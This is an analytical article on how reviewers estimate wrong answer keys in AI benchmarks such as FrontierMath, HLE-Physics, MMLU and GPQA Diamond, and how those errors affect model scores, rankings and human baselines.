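A review's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty items it identifies. If 42% of FrontierMath's problems had errors in 2024 and reviewers found errors in 5%, their sensitivity was about 12% (0.05 / 0.42), assuming no false alarms. At that sensitivity, a review would report an error rate of only about 12% even if every problem were faulty. A low reported rate is therefore reassuring only if the organiser has evidence that the reviewers can find errors.

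Hidden test items with planted errors provide one kind of evidence. *Capture–recapture estimation* provides another, using natural errors. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch another batch. If half the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

With two reviewers, the shared errors play the part of the marked fish. Suppose two physicists independently check the same 300 items. One finds 20 wrong keys, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The first physicist has found 10 of the second's 15 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 67%. If 20 errors are 67% of the total, there are 30 altogether. The general formula is

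*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each reviewer found, *m* is the number that both found and *N* is the estimated total. The two physicists found 25 different errors between them, so they probably missed about five.

The latent-class models described earlier need three reviewers because they estimate how often each reviewer misses flaws and how often each raises false alarms. Capture–recapture can use two reviewers because it assumes there are no false alarms, which leaves three unknowns instead of five. Someone therefore has to check that each reported error is real before applying the formula. If three of the first physicist's 20 reports were false alarms that the second physicist did not report, the estimate should be 25.5 instead of 30.

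The method also assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. This is seldom true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose a benchmark contains 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer independently finds 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find 20 on average, and they will have about 16 in common. The formula then gives about 24 errors, although there are 40. Reviewers who read the same rationale or search the same web pages will also tend to miss the same errors, which lowers the estimate further.

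Low sensitivity also makes the estimate imprecise. If FrontierMath had 147 faulty problems and two independent reviewers each found 12% of them, each list would contain about 18 errors and the lists would have about two in common. The formula gives 162 for an overlap of two, but 324 for an overlap of one and 108 for an overlap of three, so one fewer shared error doubles the estimate and one more cuts it by a third. The method is of little use unless reviewers find a good share of the errors or the sample is very large.

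In a December 2026 study, Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, to 12 language models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models chose the same answer on 69 questions where that answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not resolve the other six.

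One of the wrong keys was for a question about how importing an entertainment system from China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only domestic production.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of those. Unanimous disagreement therefore had a sensitivity of about 40%, although nearly all of the disputed keys were wrong. Applying the capture–recapture formula to the two lists gives

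85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158

wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. The two methods together found 114, so they may have missed about 44. With an overlap of this size, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 130 to 185.

This estimate depends on whether the MMLU-Redux reviewers checked all 5,406 questions. EconoTimes describes 35 of the disputed questions as "not covered" by the earlier work, which could mean that the reviewers approved the answer keys or that they never saw the questions. If they never saw the questions, the calculation doesn't apply. If they approved the keys, their sensitivity was only 54%, on questions much easier than those in HLE or FrontierMath.

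Capture–recapture could also be informative for FrontierMath. Epoch AI would need to compare the errors found by the original second reviewers, the AI-assisted review and the people who checked that review, using only problems that all of them had examined. The published totals do not show how many errors were found by more than one of them.

### Audits that start from a model's failures

Experts have too little time to check every question, so they often begin with those that a strong model got wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks. For four of them, physicists reviewed only the questions on which the benchmark's grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts. For the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed every question in the audit set.

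The reviewers assigned each failure to one of three causes. A *model error* means the model gave a wrong answer to a sound question. A *grader error* means the scoring program rejected a right answer, for example because the model wrote P/(3√6) and the key had the equivalent √6P/18. A *benchmark error* means the question or key was faulty, which includes ambiguity and missing assumptions.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions audited | Benchmark errors | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | After |
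|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Higher scores can have causes other than bad answer keys. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, reviewers attributed most of the failures to the grader, so better scoring software would have recovered many of the lost points without any change to the questions. On HLE-Physics, grader errors caused only 4 of the 98 failures, and model errors caused 8.

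One of the faulty HLE answer keys gives −√2 as the ratio (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄), where the angles are between stars as seen by an observer. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The writer derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. A reviewer who only followed the reasoning could easily have missed the mistake.

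The rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics from 47.3% to 78.7% is not strong evidence that the excluded questions were faulty, because removing questions a model fails raises its score whether or not the questions are sound. The initial score is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202. Removing any 86 questions that the model always fails would raise it to 95.5 / 116, or 82%. The evidence that the excluded questions were faulty therefore has to come from the physicists' judgments.

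Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the audit come from different sets of questions. They point out that the audit did not simply remove hard questions, because the model had often answered an excluded question correctly and lost the point to a wrong answer key. Other models' scores also rose, and Claude Fable 5's went from 47.0% to 75.7%. But these gains are not independent confirmation, since strong models tend to fail the same questions.

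The reviewers found benchmark errors in 86 of the 98 questions they checked, or 88%, but that rate doesn't apply to all 202 questions because they checked only those the model had failed. The 86 questions with errors are 43% of the total. The true share could be higher because nobody checked the 104 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. If a tenth of those also had errors, the share would be 48%.

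Errors in the unchecked questions are likely to favour the model. If the answer key is wrong and the model makes the same mistake as the question writer, the grader marks the answer correct and the auditors don't check the question. The corrected benchmark therefore removes only the wrong keys that lowered the model's score, so the score may still be too high.

The reviewers were physics PhD students who saw an AI system's preliminary review alongside the question, the answer key and the model's response. The preliminary review could have biased them towards blaming the benchmark. Two students independently reviewed 84 of the HLE-Physics questions and gave the same label to 60 (71%). On each of the other 24, one student chose benchmark error and the other chose grader error or model error, and a third review settled the dispute. Even if all 24 disputes were wrongly settled as benchmark errors,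 62 benchmark errors would remain, or 31% of the 202 questions. That is about twice HLE's overall disagreement rate of 15.4%.

CMT-Benchmark and CritPt give less biased estimates of the fault rate because the physicists did not choose questions based on whether a model had failed them. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions (60%) on CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 (38%) on CritPt. They repaired 29 of the 30 on CMT-Benchmark, so the higher score there cannot be due to removing questions that models failed. Many of the faults were missing conventions. For example, one CritPt problem about the energy of a magnetic system did not specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

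CritPt's score change is harder to interpret. Its official answers are not public, so reviewers worked out their own and graded the model against those. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems in their original wording, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. So most of the increase came from the new answers, a different grader or the choice of problems. Reviewers could also use AI tools, though they were responsible for verifying the results. Any reviewer who relied on a model for a difficult step may have written an answer that favours similar models.

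Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, according to Ansari and colleagues, and its Fable 5.1 model then scored 88.4%. The two teams evidently agree that CritPt had many faults. If each team published which problems it had found faulty, others could use the overlap to estimate how many faulty problems both had missed.

A better design is to check all the failures and a random sample of the successes. Suppose a model fails 200 questions in a benchmark of 1,000. Experts find faults in 120 of those questions, and in 2 of 50 chosen at random from the 800 it got right. The 4% rate among the successes implies another 32 faulty questions, for a total of 152, or 15%. Because the sample is small, the number among the successes could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 108, which gives an overall rate of 13% to 23%. That range is wide, but an audit of the failures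 alone would give no upper limit.

*From Small to Large* (2026) uses a similar design to check medical questions. Its sample combined 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models got wrong, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve got right. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the questions in random order without seeing the other models' answers, and flagged 136. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, upheld 125 of the flags. Removing these questions raised every model's score by two to three points.

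The 125 flags amount to 20% of the 612 questions, but this doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark because most of the sample came from questions that were difficult for the models. No clinician confirmed the flags. The second reviewer was told to defend the answer key, which makes it more cautious but doesn't give it medical knowledge that the first reviewer lacked.

An AI auditor is also likely to share the tested models' mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the models' answers among the questions lowered this to 26% or 27%. The models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), which the study calls candidates for review rather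 than errors. The agreement could come partly from wrong keys and partly from options that mislead every model in the same way.

### Estimates for GPQA Diamond

Estimates of the share of faulty questions are much lower for GPQA Diamond than for HLE. Recchia and colleagues' experts marked 7 of Diamond's 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable. According to LabIndex, a website that describes AI benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% (about 10 to 20 questions) are invalid. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. It reports that up to 12% of the questions were faulty but gives no separate rate for Diamond.

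Both reports are secondhand, so their figures deserve less weight than the review by Recchia and colleagues. That review may have missed errors, because its experts did not answer the questions blind. A rate of 5% to 10% would be consistent with the earlier calculation that about 15 unsound questions (8%) could survive in a set the size of Diamond if validators often shared the writer's mistakes.

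High model scores also put a rough limit on how many of the keys can be wrong. The best model on Vals AI's September list matched about 189 of the 198 keys, so if 20 questions were invalid, it must have matched the key on at least 11 of them. That could happen if the keyed option is still recognisable despite bad wording, as with the question about a quantum channel, or if the model saw the answers during training. Eleven matches would be surprising if all 20 keys were simply wrong and the model had solved the questions independently, since even random guessing would match only about five.

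The audit that Daily News describes reportedly raised the best models' accuracy to about 98%, from an apparent ceiling of 92% or 93%. Removing a few questions can have this effect. On a set of 198, a model that scores 93% has about 14 answers marked wrong, and excluding ten of them would raise its score to 98%. As with HLE-Physics, the increase alone doesn't prove that the questions were faulty. The auditor has published reasons for each exclusion, which specialists could check.

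Checking answer keys that conflict with models' answers has confirmed only a few errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports on three Diamond questions that its researchers checked by hand. They found independent evidence that one had a wrong key, judged another ambiguous, and found that the third listed the same wrong option twice. The repeated option makes guessing easier but doesn't make the key wrong. The researchers treat agreement among models as a reason to review a key, and caution that the number of flagged questions is not an error rate.

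*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for suspect answer keys using statistical patterns in the answers of weaker and stronger models. It flagged 6 of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option other than the one in the key. The paper treats GPQA's keys as correct and attributes the pattern to well-designed wrong options. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern, because stronger models would converge on the right answer instead of the one in the key. A specialist would have to solve each of the six questions to tell which explanation applies.

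## What wrong keys do to scores and comparisons

Audits have put the share of faulty questions as low as 3.5% on GPQA Diamond and as high as 42% in the original FrontierMath. How far these faults distort a model's score depends on how the model answers the faulty questions. Let *q* again be the share of sound items, *c* the model's accuracy on them and *m* its rate of matching the key on unsound ones. The observed score is

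*S* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*m*

This is the earlier formula for validators with a model in the validator's place. Readers want to know *c*, but leaderboards report *S*. Suppose that 90% of a benchmark's items are sound, and two models take it:

| | Accuracy on sound items (*c*) | Matches on unsound items (*m*) | Score (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 10% | 89.2% |
| Model B | 94% | 50% | 89.6% |

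Model B gets three times as many correctly keyed questions wrong as Model A, but ranks higher because its answers match more of the wrong keys. For example, if the key gives 100 °C as the boiling point of water in La Paz, Model A loses a point for the correct answer, 88 °C, and Model B gains one for answering 100 °C, the boiling point at sea level.

### When rankings survive

The weaker model outscores the stronger one only if its advantage on unsound items is more than *q* / (1 − *q*) times its disadvantage on sound ones. With 90% of items sound, that ratio is 9, so a model that trails by 4 points in *c* scores higher overall only if its *m* is more than 36 points higher. In the example, its *m* is 40 points higher.

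| Share of sound items | Gap in *m* that cancels a 1-point lead in *c* | Gap that cancels a 4-point lead | Gap that cancels a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 points | 76 points | impossible |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points | 90 points |
| 74% | 3 points | 11 points | 28 points |
| 58% | 1.4 points | 6 points | 14 points |

A benchmark with many wrong keys can still rank models correctly if they all have about the same *m*. This is probably true of FrontierMath, whose 2026 revision raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's announcements. FrontierMath asks for a specific mathematical object, often a large integer, so a model that works out the right answer has almost no chance of matching a wrong key. With *m* close to zero for every model, the score is roughly *qc*.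 The models stay in the same order, but a 10-point lead in ability shrinks to about 6 points in the scores.

Multiple-choice questions leave more room for *m* to vary, because a wrong key is always one of a few visible options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* gives an example from tests of reward models, which score other models' responses and help to train them. One reward model matched the key on 78% of the items that the study had identified as mislabelled, while its peers matched 38%. This 40-point gap equals the one between Models A and B. The study suggests that the model may have seen the test data in training, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Reward models showed no such tendency on factual multiple-choice questions, so a gap this large may be rare on benchmarks like GPQA. Even a rare gap could matter, though. If 5% of GPQA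 Diamond is unsound, a 40-point gap in *m* changes the difference between two models' scores by 2 points, and the top six models on Vals AI's September list were within 2 points of one another.

Researchers first studied this problem systematically on image classifiers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet. Removing the errors they found in ImageNet hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. But on just the 1,428 images for which human checkers had agreed on a different label, NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first.

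In the formula, the larger models had a higher *m*. They had trained on images labelled in much the same way as the test images, so they may have learned the labellers' regular mistakes. To see how many errors would change the ranking, Northcutt and colleagues gradually removed correctly labelled images from the test set, which raised the share of originally mislabelled images from 2.9%. Once it reached 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels, although the original labels still favoured ResNet-50.

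The researchers used a ResNet-50 to find the suspect images, which makes the reversal less striking. A corrected label was one that ResNet-50 had proposed and the checkers had accepted, so ResNet-50 and the similar ResNet-18 had an advantage over NASNet on these images. Most of the errors in ImageNet were also left uncorrected, which weakens the evidence from the stable overall ranking. When experts later checked a sample of the images that the method had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated label error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

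Language models don't usually train on thousands of answers from the people who wrote the benchmark, so there is less reason to expect *m* to rise with a model's size, and it may even fall. The item-response study found mislabelled items by looking for questions on which stronger models matched the key less often than weaker ones. A panel of language models classified 95% of its 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled. This method can find only the wrong keys that count against strong models, so it doesn't show how common other wrong keys are. The kind it can find narrow the gap between good and bad models but seldom reverse it.

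Grading errors can affect rankings more because they vary between models. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two automatic judges grade five models on 4,181 olympiad problems. Changing the judge changed which model came first. On the hardest problems, the weaker judge lowered one model's score by 12 points and raised another's by 4. Mathematicians examined 100 of the cases where the judges disagreed about one model's answers. In 14 of them, the problem or its reference answer was at fault, even though a mathematician had already gone through the whole set twice to repair it.

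A model can lose marks for noticing that a question is faulty. One problem in Ballon and colleagues' source data asked for the perimeter of a figure that was missing. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the judge marked it wrong because the answer in the key was 23. A model that had memorised the answer or guessed it by luck would have been marked correct.

Memorised answers can also make *m* differ between models, but they don't seem to reorder leaderboards much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) ranked 47 public models on 3,691 test items and again on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models that the researchers deliberately trained on test items moved sharply, so the method can detect heavy memorisation. It might miss a model that memorised a wrong answer so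 well that it gave the same answer to the paraphrase.

Rankings are much less stable at the very top. *AI Cartography* (2026) statistically corrected the scores on a large leaderboard for noise and found that the overall order of models stayed mostly the same (correlation 0.86). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. First place is especially unreliable because the model that comes first is likely to have been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this effect inflated the leader's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On a set of 198 questions like those in Diamond, a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of 1.5 points. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to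 compare results.

### Is expert agreement a ceiling on scores?

GPQA's lead author has argued that a benchmark with many faulty questions can still be very useful if readers know the score above which gains are no longer good evidence of knowledge. The author proposes using the 74% post-hoc agreement on the unfiltered collection as this ceiling. On this view, rising scores up to 74% show that models know more science. Above 74%, models must be matching keys that experts did not agree with, so further gains largely reflect skill at predicting question writers' mistakes.

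The argument assumes that 74% is the share of sound items. As the earlier calculations showed, the true share could be well above or below the agreement rate. If it were 85%, a model that went from 74% to 80% could have improved by answering more of the sound questions correctly.

Even if exactly 74% of items were sound, a perfect scientist would probably score more than 74%, because random guessing on the unsound items would match a quarter of their keys and bring the score to 80.5%. The author also assumes that models below the ceiling learn to answer the sound questions before they start to match the unsound keys, but they might do both at once. A model with *c* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.30 scores 74.4%, which looks like the end of the useful range even though the model still gets a tenth of the sound questions wrong.

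A model can score past the ceiling only by matching wrong keys, either because it predicts the writer's mistake or because it makes the same one. Suppose the key says that water boils at 100 °C in La Paz. To predict this mistake, a model has to know that the correct answer is 88 °C and suspect that the writer forgot the altitude. The author considers this a useful skill in its own right, since understanding other people's errors matters in many fields. But a model that forgot the altitude itself would also answer 100 °C, and its higher score would then be a sign of less knowledge. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases. Asking the model the same question in an ordinary conversation might, because a model that was predicting the key should then say 88 °C.

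A model may also have memorised the key. To solve one faulty problem in Ballon and colleagues' data, a model must find the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem from any round of a particular mathematics competition. GPT-5 answered correctly without being given the competition problems, so it had either seen them in training or guessed.

There is some evidence against widespread memorisation of GPQA Diamond. *VeRA* (2026) turned the 198 questions into 871 variants. Sixteen models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. If 5% of the original keys were wrong, and the models had matched all of those wrong keys from memory but only a quarter of the keys for the corresponding variants, their average would have been nearly 4 points lower on the variants. However, language models checked the variants' answers and may have approved some wrong ones. *VeRA* does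 not treat the comparison as a test of whether models had seen the questions, and the 16 models did not include those that now lead the ranking.

### What a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond means

The best scores on GPQA Diamond are now far above 74%. On Vals AI's list of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.20%, just behind the leader's 95.45%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have stopped distinguishing between them. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

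The 74% ceiling comes from the whole collection of 546 questions, whereas the organisers chose Diamond's 198 because experts had agreed with their keys. These scores on Diamond therefore do not show that models have become good at predicting writers' mistakes. GPQA's lead author put the share of objectively correct questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%. The author guessed that validators seldom matched a key for the wrong reasons, and concluded that scores above 74% on Diamond still measure ability.

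The scores support this guess. If only 74% of Diamond questions were sound, a model that answered all of those correctly would still have to match the answer key on 82% of the unsound ones to score 95.45%. It is much more plausible that at least 90% of the questions are sound.

A high score doesn't show whether the remaining errors are the model's or the answer key's. The leader on Vals AI's list missed about nine questions, and estimates of the number of invalid questions run from 7 to 20, so the model may have failed nine sound questions or correctly rejected nine wrong keys. If the seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable all had plainly wrong keys, a flawless scientist would score 96.5%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. A score of 100% would then be suspicious, because the model would have made the same seven mistakes as the question writers or learned them from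 a copy of the key.

### Why the experts' score is a poor human baseline

Leaderboards often compare models with the experts who validated GPQA. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as questions on which experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. *USA* (2026), a paper about training language agents, gives these figures as the human baselines for Diamond. It also states that Diamond contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly, which would make those experts' accuracy on Diamond 100%.

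People's 65% score comes from the unfiltered collection, which included the questions that validators got wrong and the organisers later left out of Diamond. It isn't directly comparable with a model's score on Diamond, which is an easier and cleaner set of questions.

Recalculating the same validators' accuracy on Diamond alone would not solve the problem, because their answers helped decide which questions were included. The GPQA paper reports that they were about 81% accurate on Diamond, but the selection rule guaranteed at least 50% whatever their ability, because at least one of the two validators for each question had to match the answer key.

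Suppose 90% of experts can correctly answer each question in the easy half of a collection, and 40% can correctly answer each question in the hard half. Experts then average 65% overall. If the organisers keep only the questions that two validators both answer correctly, about 84% of the remaining questions come from the easy half. New experts of the same ability would average 82% on this filtered set, while the two validators would score 100%. Neither the 65% nor the 100% is a fair comparison for a model tested on the filtered set.

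The non-experts' score has the opposite bias because, according to Vals AI, Diamond includes only questions that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. Their average on Diamond therefore can't be above 33%, so the 34% on the leaderboards can't be right for this set. The original validators' results on Diamond exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts, since they overstate the experts' score and understate the non-experts'.

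A fair human baseline needs experts who did not help make the benchmark. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. Its o1 model scored 77.3%, higher than the experts, but OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. New experts are still at a disadvantage when the key contains a writer's mistake, because they lose the point if they answer correctly. The organisers also chose the questions partly because outsiders found them hard.

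The conditions under which experts are tested also matter. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of its tasks and paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They had the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems. The baseline for each task was the best of at least two human attempts. This sets a demanding standard but favours lucky attempts, as first place on a leaderboard does. An average would better show what a typical expert can do.

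### A correct key and a valid test

Correcting every key in GPQA would make its scores easier to interpret, but would not show that they measure scientific ability. In one sample question, a chemist complains that some compounds are "on top of each other". The keyed answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, because chemists use the phrase for substances that end up in the same place in chromatography, a method of separating mixtures. The key is right, but a capable chemist who had never heard the phrase might answer incorrectly. Another sample question asks for the third excited energy level of a simple quantum system and how many states share it, which takes two standard formulas and a little arithmetic. Experts could agree on every answer in a set of questions of either kind, even if the set left out most of what scientists do.

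From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects to companies that present GPQA as a test of reasoning. GPQA's organisers wanted questions that intelligent outsiders could not answer, so on this view the benchmark tests narrow expertise by design. This is a fair criticism of the label, but many of the questions also require several steps of reasoning from that expert knowledge. A single percentage can't show whether a model lacked the knowledge or the reasoning.

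Researchers can check whether benchmarks are valid by comparing how they rank models. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (*convergent validity*), and more similarly than two tests of different abilities (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. One measure meant to detect social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

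These results do not prove that the capability benchmarks are invalid. The models ranged from very small to very large, and because large models tend to be better at almost everything, the rankings would be similar even if each test measured what it was meant to. Desai and colleagues also had to group the benchmarks themselves, because many developers describe the target ability only vaguely. Still, even with corrected answer keys, a reader could not tell whether a "reasoning" score reflects reasoning or general ability.

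GPQA's lead author argues for this reason that validity matters more than high agreement. Organisers can easily raise agreement by collecting questions from the internet or having a model generate them, but the resulting test may reveal little about the work people care about. Experts would agree on nearly every answer in a set of school physics questions, for example, but today's models would all get full marks. A set of difficult, realistic questions with some wrong keys would be more informative, at least until models had answered most of the questions with correct keys. FrontierMath supports this argument, since it ranked models in broadly the right order even though 42% of its problems had errors.

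One objection is that validity depends on the keys more than this suggests. Wrong keys are probably most common among the hardest questions, because reviewers are least able to check those and filtering for difficulty lets more wrong keys through. The errors would then affect the questions that were supposed to make the benchmark valid. Random errors also weaken the correlations that researchers use to test validity. By a standard result in test theory, if two abilities were perfectly correlated but each test had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the scores would be only about 0.8. Two good benchmarks with poor keys could therefore appear to measure different things.

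Wrong keys matter more as scores rise. When the best model solved 2% of FrontierMath, the benchmark's wrong keys mattered less than whether its problems resembled real mathematical research. At a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, faulty questions may account for most of the remaining failures, so wrong keys matter a great deal when comparing two leading models.

Both the ranking and a corrected key may be of little help to someone who wants to know what the models can do at work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" and points out that realistic tasks seldom have short answers that are simply right or wrong. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to its *Our latest work* page, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.
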